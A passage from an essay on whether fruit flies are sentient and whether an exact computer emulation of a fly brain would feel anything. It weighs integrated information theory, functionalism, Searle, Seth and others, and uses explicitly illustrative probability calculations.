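The threshold could be extremely low. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026), a paper on what to assume about other minds, reviews proposals for when a risk becomes too small to matter. The proposed thresholds tend to fall between one in ten quadrillion and one in ten thousand. If "realistic" only meant more likely than one in ten thousand, almost nobody could object to the second claim.

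The organizers present the declaration's mildness as deliberate. Andrews calls the position "fairly conservative" and says they chose a declaration because a review paper would reflect only its authors' views. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who signed although he generally dislikes open letters, told Quanta Magazine that the text is worded more carefully than the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. The Cambridge Declaration flatly asserted that humans are not unique in having the neural structures that generate consciousness.

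Some people would still refuse to sign. Key and colleagues concluded that the fruit fly lacks the circuits needed to feel pain, and they consider the evidence of insect experience inadequate. Anyone who accepts the third claim would also have to consider a fly's welfare, even if they had never thought about it before. So the complaint is fair about the second claim, which gives little indication of how likely fly sentience is, but not about the Declaration as a whole.

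### Is the evidence too thin?

Other critics think the Declaration claims too much. The Hill's *It’s ‘irresponsible’ to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* describes a scientist at the launch who told Birch he wasn't sure the Declaration was a good idea. He worried people would see it as overstating the evidence. Birch answered that it was a fair description of the science and "not a work of advocacy".

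The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau made the objection in detail in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (The Transmitter, 2024). Scientists have not agreed on a sign of phenomenal consciousness in the brain, so the Declaration relies on learning, memory and problem-solving. But phenomenal consciousness is by definition different from the ability to behave flexibly, and flexible behavior can occur without it. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet can avoid obstacles there and learn to react to threats. Decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Lau concludes that none of the evidence "unequivocally points to phenomenal consciousness".

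He is right about that, but the second claim doesn't require unequivocal evidence. Blindsight shows that a creature can avoid obstacles without seeing them consciously, but the behavior would be worthless as evidence only if it were just as likely without experience as with it, and blindsight doesn't show that. Like Adamo's cockroach leg, the decapitated insects are a bigger problem for the argument that flies are sentient, because it then has to rest on behavior that needs the brain.

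Lau's objections to the first claim are stronger. Some well-known researchers, such as Joseph LeDoux, doubt that even rodents are conscious, so it is unclear who shares the "wide agreement" that the Declaration mentions. Lau also complains that media reports gave the impression that experts had declared insects conscious. Quanta Magazine's headline did this, though the article quotes the Declaration's weaker wording.

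According to Lau, Birch replied privately that consciousness and the capacities behind flexible behavior may turn out to be the same thing in practice, or at least closely related. In *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, Birch (2025) gives a longer answer as a dialogue. Its skeptic demands that scientists explain behavior only by causes they have independently shown to exist and to be capable of producing it. Darwin met this standard by studying how breeders change animals before he appealed to natural selection, but nobody has met it for conscious states.

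The moderate character replies that we know from our own case that experience affects what we do. For example, he went back to a museum because he had enjoyed his last visit. He infers that other people have experiences because that best explains their behavior, and he thinks the same inference works for toddlers and dogs. He says that denying that a dog feels its excitement as we feel ours would put a "weird gulf" between similar creatures for no reason.

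This is a good argument about dogs, but it weakens as the animals become less like us. A fly's brain is much smaller than a human's and built very differently, so a gulf between flies and people would be less strange. Birch's other argument applies better to flies. He thinks scientists should also consider the harm of refusing to recognize experience that exists, which could be large for animals that people use in enormous numbers. His skeptic also accepts caution in animal welfare, so one can doubt the Declaration's second claim and still act much as the third recommends.

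### Andrews's proposal to assume that all animals are conscious

Andrews goes further than the Declaration she helped write. She proposes that scientists assume all animals are conscious and study how they are conscious instead of which ones are. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* summarizes her argument. She applied the markers that Birch's team had used for crabs and octopuses to the nematode *C. elegans*. By those standards, there is substantial evidence that the worm is sentient, though researchers have long presumed that it isn't.

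Andrews concludes that we can't use markers to determine where consciousness stops. Researchers keep finding new ones, and a missing marker proves little because nobody knows which biology consciousness requires. She thinks markers would be more useful for learning what an animal's experience is like. Her proposal would treat the worm whose connectome drove the digital sphinx as conscious by default, whereas Klein and Barron hold that the worm experiences nothing.

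Brown and Birch defend the markers. They accept that the worm makes simple trade-offs, but think the mechanism is plausibly too simple to support experience. They argue that researchers should look at what kind of trade-off an animal makes and which neurons carry it out. This would remove some of the worm's markers but keep the bumblebee's.

A second dispute is about what it means when a marker is missing. Branding (2025), in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, places Birch among those who think that animals without markers probably aren't conscious, and Andrews among those who think we can't conclude anything. Probability theory favors Birch in principle. If $S$ means that an animal is sentient and $B$ that it shows the marker, then

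$$P(S) = P(B)\,P(S \mid B) + P(\neg B)\,P(S \mid \neg B)$$

The estimate before the test is a weighted average of the two possible estimates after it. So if finding the marker would raise the estimate, a proper search that doesn't find the marker must lower it, as with the insects that don't limp.

But the reduction can be tiny. Suppose that 10% of sentient species show some marker and 2% of insentient ones do (both numbers are invented). An observer who starts with a 20% estimate that a species is sentient would raise it to about 56% on finding the marker, but lower it only to about 19% on not finding it. Markers that scientists derived from humans may well be rare among sentient invertebrates, so Andrews could be nearly right in practice. And if nobody has looked for the marker, its absence from the literature is almost no evidence against sentience.

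*Everything and nothing is conscious* supports much of Andrews's proposal by separating two kinds of assumption. An "actual hypothesis" is what the evidence best supports, and a "working hypothesis" is what helps researchers make discoveries. A fly laboratory could adopt "flies are conscious" as a working hypothesis without believing it. The paper warns that people may lose track of the difference, because ideas they keep exploring come to seem more plausible.

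The proposal also has a circularity problem. Andrews hopes that research on many animals will produce a secure theory of consciousness, which could then show that some of them aren't conscious. But if researchers build the theory partly from flies, on the assumption that flies are conscious, they can't use it as independent evidence about whether flies are conscious. They would need to test it on subjects whose consciousness they can establish in some other way, which at present means mostly people who can report what they feel. The proposal could still be productive within those limits because, as Andrews pointed out to Quanta Magazine, almost every university already has fruit flies and nematodes to study.

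### Putting a number on it

Nobody can turn the Declaration's signatures into a probability that flies are sentient. A useful survey would sample researchers regardless of their views and include separate questions on whether fruit flies in particular have any experience at all and whether they feel pain.

*Everything and nothing is conscious* contains several percentages that apply to insects. Its purpose is to compare ways of choosing an assumption, so the numbers serve as illustrations:

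| Figure | What it applies to | Role in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ants | An example of weighing an animal's possible pain |
| 25%, 50% or 75% | Beings that resemble ones already accepted as conscious | Possible starting points before new evidence |
| 10–90% | The same beings | A starting range for people who don't want to pick one number |
| 50% | Invertebrates other than octopuses, crabs and their relatives | Part of a simple scale that ordinary people could apply |

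None of these figures comes from experiments on flies. The 50% is the easiest to misquote, because it looks like an estimate for insects. In the paper, it is part of a rule of thumb that someone might adopt for convenience, alongside 90% for mammals and 80% for birds.

The available evidence doesn't narrow the range of 10–90% much. Suppose that everything biologists have observed in flies, taken together, is three times as likely if flies are sentient as if they aren't. Someone who started at 10% would move to 25%, and someone who started at 90% would move to about 96%. With a factor of ten, which seems generous, they would end up at about 53% and 99%, and would still disagree, mostly because they started from different probabilities.

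Multiplying many small factors into a large one is valid only if the markers are independent. Two independent markers that each triple the odds would together raise them ninefold, but multiplying the factors for the first three criteria for pain would count the same anatomy three times.

Whether the probability is 10% or 90% hardly matters for the Declaration's third claim. Even 10% is far above one in a thousand, which, according to *Everything and nothing is conscious*, is already too high to count as negligible on every view it compares. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether flies are sentient, because at 10% they probably aren't and at 90% they probably are.

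## Whether an exact copy of a feeling fly would feel

Suppose living flies do feel, and engineers scan one in far more detail than any existing map shows. They write a program that calculates the activity of every neuron in its brain and nerve cord, including the effects of neuropeptides and electrical synapses. The program runs on an ordinary computer and controls a virtual body. When virtual heat reaches a leg, the simulated neurons do exactly what the living fly's neurons would do.

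The program has to calculate this activity rather than replay a recording of it. A recording would match the activity of the fly's neurons exactly, but if someone silenced one neuron partway through, the others would carry on as before. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, exclude such recordings for this reason, along with files that merely store a connectome. In the imagined copy, silencing a neuron has the same consequences as in the fly.

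### Replacing a fly's neurons one at a time

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. A functionalist would expect the copy to feel what the fly would have felt, since its parts do the same things in the same circumstances. The best-known argument for this is a thought experiment about the human brain that the philosopher David Chalmers developed in 1995. With a fly, it goes like this:

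1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a tiny chip that responds to every incoming signal as the neuron did. The rest of the brain works as before.
2. The surgeon continues until chips have replaced all 139,255 neurons in the brain. The fly behaves normally throughout.
3. If the fly now feels nothing, its feelings either stopped at one particular replacement or faded over many.
4. A sudden stop would mean that a single neuron made all the difference, which seems arbitrary.
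5. Fading would mean that, halfway through, the fly reacted as if to severe pain but felt only a faint ache. This also seems unlikely, so the feelings probably survive.

The last step works better for people than for flies. A person whose experience had faded would sincerely say that a burn was agonizing while barely feeling it. Chalmers found it hard to believe that someone who was thinking clearly could be so wrong about their own experience. But a fly probably has no beliefs about its experience, so fading wouldn't make it wrong about anything. Its pain could weaken while its escape circuits kept working.

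A functionalist can reply by first making the argument about people. If that argument shows that experience in general depends on function, the conclusion applies to flies too. This reply seems fair, but it makes the case for the copied fly depend entirely on what we conclude about people.

The surgeon's fly also differs from the imagined copy. After the surgery, the fly has 139,255 separate chips, connected as its neurons were. The copy is a program on a computer whose processors are not connected that way. To turn the fly into the copy, someone would have to move the work of two chips onto a shared processor, then three, and so on. The behavior would still never change, so a functionalist would say that the feelings survive this too, but anyone who thinks the physical connections matter would say that they fade as the chips are replaced.

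In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) used variations on the replacement argument to criticize integrated information theory, a theory of the second kind. He thought both this theory and functionalism had something to offer, and he wasn't trying to prove functionalism.

### How closely the function has to match

Functionalists disagree about which functions matter for feeling. If only outward behavior mattered, an enormous table listing the right movement for every possible history of sensory input would feel whatever a fly feels, which most people find hard to accept.

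Kanai and Ma use a small example to show what such a table lacks. Two switches, $x$ and $y$, are each set to 0 or 1, and $u$ is an input:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

At each step, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, and $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of $x$ and $u$ was 1. An observer sees only the output, $x$. One device could carry out these steps with two memory cells that it keeps overwriting. Another could use a new pair of components for each step, so signals only move forward. A third could look up the output in a table. All three produce the same output for inputs up to a fixed length.

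The devices respond differently when someone interferes with them. Holding $y$ at 0 in the first device changes what happens from then on. To do the same in the second, the experimenter would have to hold a separate component for each step. The table has no $y$ to hold. Kanai and Ma argue that a copy has to match the original's responses to this kind of internal interference, at whatever level of detail consciousness depends on.

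Kanai and Ma leave open what that level is. In a fly it could be whole circuits, single neurons or parts of neurons. Matching only the spikes would probably be too coarse even to preserve behavior, because some neurons, such as the feeding neuron Usnea, seem to work through neuropeptides. The imagined copy includes neuropeptides, but Kanai and Ma also require the computer's own physical states to affect one another as the fly's do. They say it is a substantive question whether a standard computer meets this condition.

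Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level at which a system has to match: its behavior, its computations, its physical causal structure, its regulation of itself as an organism, or its interaction with its surroundings. The imagined copy matches the fly's behavior and computations by design, and a good virtual world might reproduce the fly's interaction with its surroundings. But a computer has a very different physical structure from a fly's brain, and it doesn't keep itself alive. The main arguments that the copy wouldn't feel start from those two differences.

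### Why integrated information theory looks at the computer

Integrated information theory starts from features that its supporters find in every experience. One is that an experience is a single whole. For example, a person doesn't see the left side of a scene separately from the right. Supporters infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a whole, with parts that affect one another so thoroughly that any cut between them would destroy something.

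A quantity called $\varphi_s$ measures this. Researchers work out how the present state of a system's physical units constrains their past and future states. They then look for the cut that weakens these constraints least, and $\varphi_s$ reflects how much that cut weakens them. If signals pass in only one direction, some cut leaves the constraints intact, so $\varphi_s$ is zero. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest $\varphi_s$ has an experience. The theory calls this set a complex, and another quantity, $\Phi$, measures how much experience it has.

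The units are physical things such as neurons or logic gates. The calculation includes a program only as the states of the gates that store it, so under the theory, whether the copied fly would feel depends on how the computer's parts affect one another.

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a small system and to a basic computer that simulates it. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. The original system has four units, which form a single complex. The computer has 117 units, including a clock and memory for the program. It takes eight updates to calculate each of the original's steps, and it reproduces the original's sequence of states for as long as it runs.

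Yet the computer as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of zero. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a $\Phi$ above 6. These complexes stayed much the same when the team gave the computer a different system to simulate.

If this holds for larger computers, a machine running the copied fly has no experience as a whole. Its small complexes might each have a little experience, but it would be unrelated to the fly's and much the same whether the program was simulating a burned fly or a resting one. Findlay and colleagues argue that size makes no difference, because a bigger computer of this design would break up into small complexes in the same way. But the computer they analyzed had only 117 logic gates, far fewer than a graphics card, and they say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate a brain's neurons without replicating its experience.

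One objection is that Marshall and colleagues analyzed the wrong units, since a programmer might group the transistors that represent one neuron and treat each group as a single unit. The theory allows large units, but each must itself be integrated, and Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails the theory's test at larger scales. Kanai and Ma reply that starting from the hardware parts is already a choice made by an outside observer. They also question the rule that only one scale can have experience. Without that rule, the simulated fly might feel something at its own scale, whatever is true at the scale of the transistors.

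*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) acknowledges that a network whose signals only move forward can reproduce the behavior of a network with loops. According to the theory, the forward-only network feels nothing and the one with loops may feel something. Critics also object that no behavioral experiment could ever show this to be right, since both networks would behave the same way. Watching the copied fly wouldn't settle the argument, which *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes as still unresolved.

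### Collins's mistake about the theory

Collins cited integrated information theory in support of substrate independence, but the theory supports only part of that idea. It doesn't require biology, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. Under the theory, however, equivalent processing isn't enough for equivalent experience.

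This was already part of the theory several years before Collins's paper. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that even a simulation of a brain's synapses and axons would not be conscious. They compared it to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer.

Collins's example of another material was neuromorphic silicon, hardware whose circuits physically resemble networks of neurons. He could still be right about this material. Marshall and colleagues think it might form a large complex, and they propose to calculate whether a small model of it does. The theory therefore allows that an artificial fly brain could feel, but it doesn't support the claim that one existing only as a program on a standard computer would.

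### Integrated information in living flies

Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) also applied the theory to real flies in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila melanogaster*. They recorded electrical activity across the flies' brains, first while the flies were awake and then under anesthesia. Within small groups of recording sites, they estimated how the activity at each site and combination of sites constrained the rest. Awake flies showed rich patterns of integrated interaction, which collapsed into isolated clusters under anesthesia. The full pattern distinguished the two states better than a single summary number did.

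The theory predicts this if awake flies have experiences and anesthetized ones don't. But a brain that coordinated behavior without feeling anything might also become less integrated under anesthesia. The experiment is better evidence that fly brains contain the loops the theory requires than that flies feel anything. Each recording site also picked up the combined activity of many neurons, so the result is a rough estimate and not a measurement of the whole brain's $\Phi$.

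Virtual electrodes in the copied fly would give the same results, because its simulated neurons behave identically. The patterns would be rich while the copy was awake and would collapse under a simulated anesthetic. But the theory requires the machine itself to be integrated, and those calculations would describe only the simulated neurons, so the copy could pass Leung's test and still feel nothing.

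### Simulated storms and living cells

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that people confuse simulating a mind with duplicating one. A simulated rainstorm, for example, leaves nobody wet. Searle considered a program that reproduces every neural firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the system reproduces the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce a mind.

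It is just as hard to believe that water pipes arranged like a burned fly's brain would feel pain. The man operating the pipes would feel no burn, but that proves little, since a single neuron in a living fly presumably feels nothing either. The question is whether the whole system feels pain, and intuitions about strange systems are a poor guide to that.

The comparison with storms also assumes that a simulation can't produce feeling. Simulated rain isn't wet, but functionalists think feeling is more like adding, which a simulated calculator really does. Kanai and Ma accept that a simulated brain doesn't duplicate the biological one, but say it may still have the organization that matters. They think anyone who denies that it feels has to say what is missing.

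In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case even an exact simulation of a fly might not feel. He presents this as a serious possibility and doesn't claim to have proved it. The same computer program can run on many machines, but Seth argues that a brain's software can't be cleanly separated from its hardware, because a neuron's signaling is bound up with the chemistry that keeps it alive. He also holds that brains constantly predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotions and moods arise from this regulation, which extends down to the metabolism of individual cells as they continually rebuild themselves.

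When a living fly goes hungry, the cells that carry its signals risk running out of fuel. In the copy, hunger is a set of numbers. The computer draws the same kind of power whether the virtual fly is starving or full, and someone can reload the fly if it "dies".

A programmer could simulate the metabolism as well. Seth would presumably answer as Searle did, that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. A better reply to Seth is that metabolism may only keep the brain running, as a power supply keeps a computer running. Feelings would then stop when metabolism stops, even though metabolism doesn't help produce them. Seth's connection between life and feeling is most plausible for hunger, thirst and pain, which concern the state of the body. It is less clear why seeing green should require a metabolism. But the bodily feelings matter most for a copied fly, because suffering depends on them.

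### McClelland's case for agnosticism

McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, thinks people who affirm artificial consciousness and people who deny it both claim more than the evidence supports. He mentions computer models of the nematode and the larval fruit fly, and asks whether reasons to think the animals are conscious would also be reasons to think their emulations are. His main argument is about future AI systems, but it applies easily to the copied fly.

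Everything scientists know about consciousness comes from studying living things. Suppose they found that organisms consciously experience whatever information their brains broadcast widely. Broadcasting might then be enough for consciousness in any system, or it might be enough only in a living brain. Studies of organisms can't distinguish these possibilities because every organism is alive. McClelland says that distinguishing them would require a deep explanation of why a process comes with any experience at all, and no current theory provides one.

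McClelland's position is harder to defend, however, because he accepts cautious inferences from people to other animals. A fly's brain differs from a person's in size and structure, and the two species have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years. The copy matches the fly's neural activity completely and differs only in its physical makeup. It isn't obvious why he allows cautious inferences from people to flies but none from the fly to its copy. He could answer that physical makeup is what the main theories disagree about. He is probably right that no experiment on the copy would settle the matter, since on every view it will act like the fly.

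Agnosticism doesn't mean giving the copy a 50% chance of feeling. McClelland says explicitly that he isn't describing evidence that happens to balance. But people who have to decide how to treat the copy may still want a number, and Chandaria and colleagues suggest a way to get one:

$$P(C \mid E) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} P(L^* = i)\, P(C_i \mid E)$$

Here $C$ means that the system is conscious, $C_i$ means that it has what theories at level $i$ require, $E$ is the evidence, and $P(L^* = i)$ is the probability that level $i$ is the one that matters. Their paper applies the formula to a living fly and gets 0.913, but they used invented evidence to show how the method works, so the figure is not an estimate of fly sentience.

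Someone might give a 50% probability to views on which matching a feeling fly's computations is enough for feeling, and think the copy would not feel on any other view. That person would give the copy a 50% chance of feeling if flies feel. If they also give flies a 30% chance of feeling, their overall estimate for the copy is 15% (50% of 30%).

### What today's virtual flies lack on each view

| View | What a copy needs | The imagined copy | Today's virtual flies |
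|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | The fly's organization, at the level that matters | Probably has it | Have simplified neurons and outside help with movement |
| Integrated information theory | Hardware that forms one complex, as the fly's brain may | Lacks it | Lack it |
| Searle | The brain's power to produce a mind | Lacks it | Lack it |
| Seth | Probably a living body to regulate | Lacks it | Lack it, and mostly lack a simulated one |

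A better map of the fly's brain would bring a simulation closer to feeling only on the functionalist view. According to integrated information theory, engineers would need different hardware, and according to Seth, they might need to build something alive. Klein and Barron's theory is closest to functionalism, though they leave open whether any nonbiological system could solve an animal's decision problems in the right way.

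McClelland thinks agnosticism about current AI is unnecessarily cautious, because we have good reasons to doubt that it is conscious. He would probably say the same of today's virtual flies, which show few of the markers that would make them serious candidates for consciousness.

### Rules for treating a copy that might feel

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, people should assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. He reasoned that treating an unfeeling copy too well is better than mistreating a feeling one. Under this rule, a virtual mouse would get the same protections as a laboratory mouse.

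Researchers routinely shock and dissect living flies and seldom have to consider their welfare, so treating a copied fly the same way would permit almost anything. The rule would protect the copy only if people first began to protect living flies, as the New York Declaration's third claim might lead them to do.

It is also unclear whether Sandberg's rule covers today's models. A strict reader would exclude them because none is an emulation. A more cautious reader might include any model that runs on a fly's connectome, and would then treat Doomfly like a laboratory fly given shocks in a learning experiment.

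Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) calls an animal or system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. Insects qualify under this definition. If an emulation of a candidate's brain shows the same behavioral markers that qualified the animal, Birch would treat the emulation as a candidate too.

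The imagined copy would pass a test for markers of sentience, but today's virtual flies would fail because none of them weighs harm against reward, becomes oversensitive after an injury or learns about a punishment that comes some time after the cue. If someone trained FlyGM to do these things, its behaviour would be weak evidence of sentience, because Birch warns that a system can display markers just because it has learned to imitate them. An untrained connectome that showed the same markers would be a much better candidate for sentience.

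Birch also argues that regulation should anticipate where the technology could plausibly go next. Programmers built hundreds of demonstrations within weeks of the latest fly map, so a government that waited for the first clear candidate for sentience might find thousands of people already running it.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, set a lower bar. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. For a current virtual fly, the probability of feeling has three parts:

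$$P(\text{flies feel}) \times P(\text{an exact copy would feel}) \times P(\text{this model is close enough})$$

Each part assumes the ones before it hold. Multiplying the earlier figures of 30% and 50% by an invented 1% for the last part gives 0.15%, or about one in 670. Some people would consider that too high to ignore. Someone who gave the last part a one-in-a-million chance would ignore the result, and the gaps in the current models make a very low figure reasonable.

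Bradley and Saad also point out that emulations would be easy to copy. If one virtual fly could suffer, a short script could run ten thousand of them.

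## Why matching a fly's behavior is a weak test

Today's virtual flies leave out much of a real fly's biology. To improve them, researchers could start with the wiring, then add electrical synapses, neuropeptides and ion channels until the simulated fly behaved exactly like a living one. They might then conclude that they had found how much of a brain's detail consciousness requires.

Researchers who built a series of increasingly exact fly models would learn how much detail fly behavior requires. To learn how much consciousness requires, they would need to copy something that is certainly conscious and have some way to tell whether the copy is conscious too. Flies are not certainly conscious, and copying one provides no way to tell whether the copy is. If living flies feel nothing, none of the models feel anything either. If living flies do feel, the most exact models might feel as well,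 or none might. The simulated flies would walk, feed and groom the same way in every case.

### Better sources than a fly

| Source of the copy | Is the source conscious? | What could show whether the copy is? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | What the copy reports, up to a point |
| A mouse | Very probably | Only behavior and simulated brain activity |
| A fruit fly | Unknown | Only behavior and simulated brain activity |
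| The worm *C. elegans* | Disputed (Klein and Barron think not) | Only behavior and simulated brain activity |

People are the best source of evidence because they can say what they experience. Suppose surgeons replaced part of a patient's visual cortex with a chip that runs a simplified model of the missing tissue. If the patient could still dodge obstacles on the left but reported seeing nothing there, the model might have kept enough detail for the behavior but too little for the experience. Something similar happens in blindsight, where people can respond to objects they say they don't see.

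A patient's reports become less useful as the chip improves. If the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly what the missing tissue would have sent, the patient will say the same things whether or not the experience has survived. McClelland cites the philosophers Udell and Schwitzgebel for this objection to the neuron-replacement argument. So even with a human patient, we can't fully check whether the copy preserves experience, though we have no doubt that the original brain had it. With a fly, both are uncertain, and matching its behavior can't reduce either uncertainty much.

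### How far a match should move an estimate

Two calculations show how little. All the numbers in them are illustrative, as are the published percentages for insects.

The first calculation asks whether a successful simulation is evidence that living flies feel. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that they do. The observer expects a good model to match the fly's behavior with probability 0.9 if flies feel and 0.85 if they don't. After a match, the estimate is

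$$P(\text{flies feel} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.85} \approx 0.31$$

The 0.9 and the 0.85 are close together because a match depends mostly on the quality of the map and the skill of the modelers. It isn't clear which should be higher. If feeling depends on chemistry that the model omits, and that chemistry also affects the fly's behavior, a match would be less likely in a world where flies feel. If the two numbers were swapped, a match would lower the estimated probability that flies feel to about 0.29.

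An observer's starting probability makes little difference to the size of the change. An observer who starts at 0.1 would move to about 0.105, and one who starts at 0.9 to about 0.905. Even ten independent matches would raise the original observer's probability to only 0.43, and ten matches by models of the same wiring are far from independent.

One match would bring the observer to even odds only if they thought a model of an unfeeling fly had about a 39% chance of succeeding, not 85%. That lower estimate would make sense if some fly behavior were nearly impossible to produce without feeling. Nobody has identified such a behavior, and the digital sphinx is a good reason to think walking isn't one.

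The second calculation, which concerns the copy, reuses the earlier three-part product for virtual flies. It assumes that a simulated fly can feel only by inheriting whatever the living fly has. The chances that flies feel (0.3) and that a computer can host experience (0.5) stay the same, but the chance that the model keeps the right detail rises from 0.01 to an equally invented 0.1:

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.015$$

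For a source that is certain to be conscious, the same model quality gives $1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, more than three times as much.

Better modeling can raise only the last factor, so even a perfect model of the fly can't exceed $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, whereas a perfect model of a person could reach 0.5. Matching the fly's behavior is some evidence for a higher last factor, since a model that can't feed or groom has probably lost something important. But if a match doubled that factor to 0.2, the result would still be only 0.03.

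Two of the assumptions behind the 0.015 could be wrong. The first is that the 0.5 and the 0.1 stay the same if flies feel. If a brain of 139,000 neurons is enough for experience, then perhaps experience arises fairly easily and both numbers should be higher. Raising them to 0.7 and 0.2 gives a product of 0.042, which is close to the figure for a person. The second is the assumption of inheritance. Under integrated information theory, for instance, small parts of the computer might have a little experience of their own, which would add to the total but have nothing to do with the fly.

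### When a simulation shows a marker

So far the match has involved ordinary behavior such as walking and feeding. Things get more awkward if a simulation shows one of the markers that biologists use as evidence of sentience. Imagine that someone gives an untrained connectome hunger and a sense of heat, and it starts to accept a hot feeder only when the sugar there is good enough. An observer who counted this behavior as evidence of pain in bees has to do at least one of the following:

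- raise the estimate that the simulation feels;
- give the marker less weight in insects;
- name some difference between insects and simulations that justifies treating them apart.

The parity problem is that an observer can't count a marker of sentience fully for the bee and ignore it in the simulation without giving a reason.

Raising the estimate for the simulation can lead to strange conclusions, because very small programs can meet many proposed conditions for consciousness. Philosophers call this the small network problem. An interviewee in Asterisk's *Are AIs People?* describes a system of five registers that each do their own arithmetic and sometimes pass a result to a central register, which shares it with the others. This is a crude global workspace, but the interviewee doesn't think it is very likely to be conscious. A program needs even less to trade off heat against sugar, since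 the formula given earlier for the bees' choices fits on one line.

### Adamo's robots

In *Do insects feel pain?*, Adamo (2016) gave the marker less weight, concluding that robots show more humanlike pain behavior than insects do and that the evidence for insect pain is weak. She did not claim to have settled the matter, and conceded that felt pain may be the mechanism "that evolution has hit upon" to produce defensive states in insects and other animals (quoted in Faunalytics' *Insects, Pain, And Robotics*).

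Adamo's 2019 paper gives examples that resemble the insect evidence quite closely. Honeybees become more likely to reject an ambiguous smell after being shaken, which some researchers interpret as a negative emotion. A robot programmed to feed and survive similarly refuses low-quality food that it would normally accept when it detects signs of an artificial predator. Another group built a robotic rat with a "discomfort" signal that switches on when the rat is wet, and it learned to find the platform in a water maze as laboratory rats do. Characters in the video game *Fallout 4* limp and guard their wounds, which no one has reported fruit flies doing.

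If these machines feel nothing, as nearly everyone assumes, they prove that the behavior is possible without feeling. But engineers can build many things that evolution probably wouldn't produce, so the robots are little guide to how often unfeeling animals would behave this way. Suppose an observer thought that 30% of feeling species and 10% of unfeeling ones would make flexible trade-offs. After learning about the robots, the observer might raise the 10% to 15%. Flexible trade-offs would then be weaker evidence of feeling, doubling the odds instead of tripling them. An observer who started with a probability of 0.3 that a species feels would end up at 0.46 instead of 0.56.

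Robert Elwood, a biologist who studies pain in crustaceans, thinks comparing insects with robots has a major flaw. In *Might insects experience pain?*, Elwood (2016) discusses robotic heads that react to clumsy trainee dentists as a patient in pain would. Engineers designed those heads to mimic people, whereas insects evolved by natural selection, and Elwood can't see what an insect would gain by acting as if it were in pain when it wasn't.

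Elwood is right about the dental robots but less convincing about insects. An unfeeling fly would benefit from jumping off a hot plate because it would avoid dying from the heat, and it wouldn't be pretending to be in pain. His better argument is that pain makes a harmful event stand out, so the animal quickly learns to avoid it. But the adjusted network of Minnick and colleagues learned to avoid an odor through a rule that can be written as two short equations. If that network feels nothing, then fast avoidance learning doesn't need feeling, and Elwood would have to point to something the fly does that the network doesn't.

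### Like effects, like causes

According to Klein's review, the philosopher Michael Tye's 2017 book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* adapts Isaac Newton's rule that effects of the same kind should, as far as possible, be given the same causes. Tye argues that if a conscious state causes some behavior in people, and an animal behaves in the same way, we should prefer the view that the same state causes the animal's behavior. We can prefer this view without fully believing it, and further information can defeat the preference.

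Ethologists have long used nearly the opposite rule. Under Morgan's canon, which dates from around 1900, they should not explain behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Klein dislikes the canon but thinks Tye should have discussed it, since Tye's rule is to assume consciousness unless there is good reason to doubt it, and the canon reverses that default. The two rules mostly amount to different prior probabilities of consciousness.

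Tye applies his rule to artificial beings too, so he attributes consciousness to suitable artificial rabbits and to Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. McClelland disagrees about Data for the same reason he is agnostic about future AI.

Tye's rule is of limited use for judging whether virtual flies have feelings. It doesn't apply when a fly pulls its leg off a hot wire, because pain doesn't cause that reflex in people. It applies better to protecting a wound for days, which current simulated flies don't do. When a virtual fly does act as if it has feelings, there is often an obvious reason not to infer that it has them. Eon's fly seems bothered by dust, but a ready-made controller moves its legs whenever a certain neuron is active enough.

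Klein complains that Tye never makes clear whether a defeater returns us to agnosticism or gives us positive reason to think that the animal feels nothing. For Eon's fly, the defeater seems to return us to whatever view we started with. The controller would produce the grooming whether or not the fly felt anything, so the grooming is not evidence for or against feeling.

### Behavior that somebody fitted

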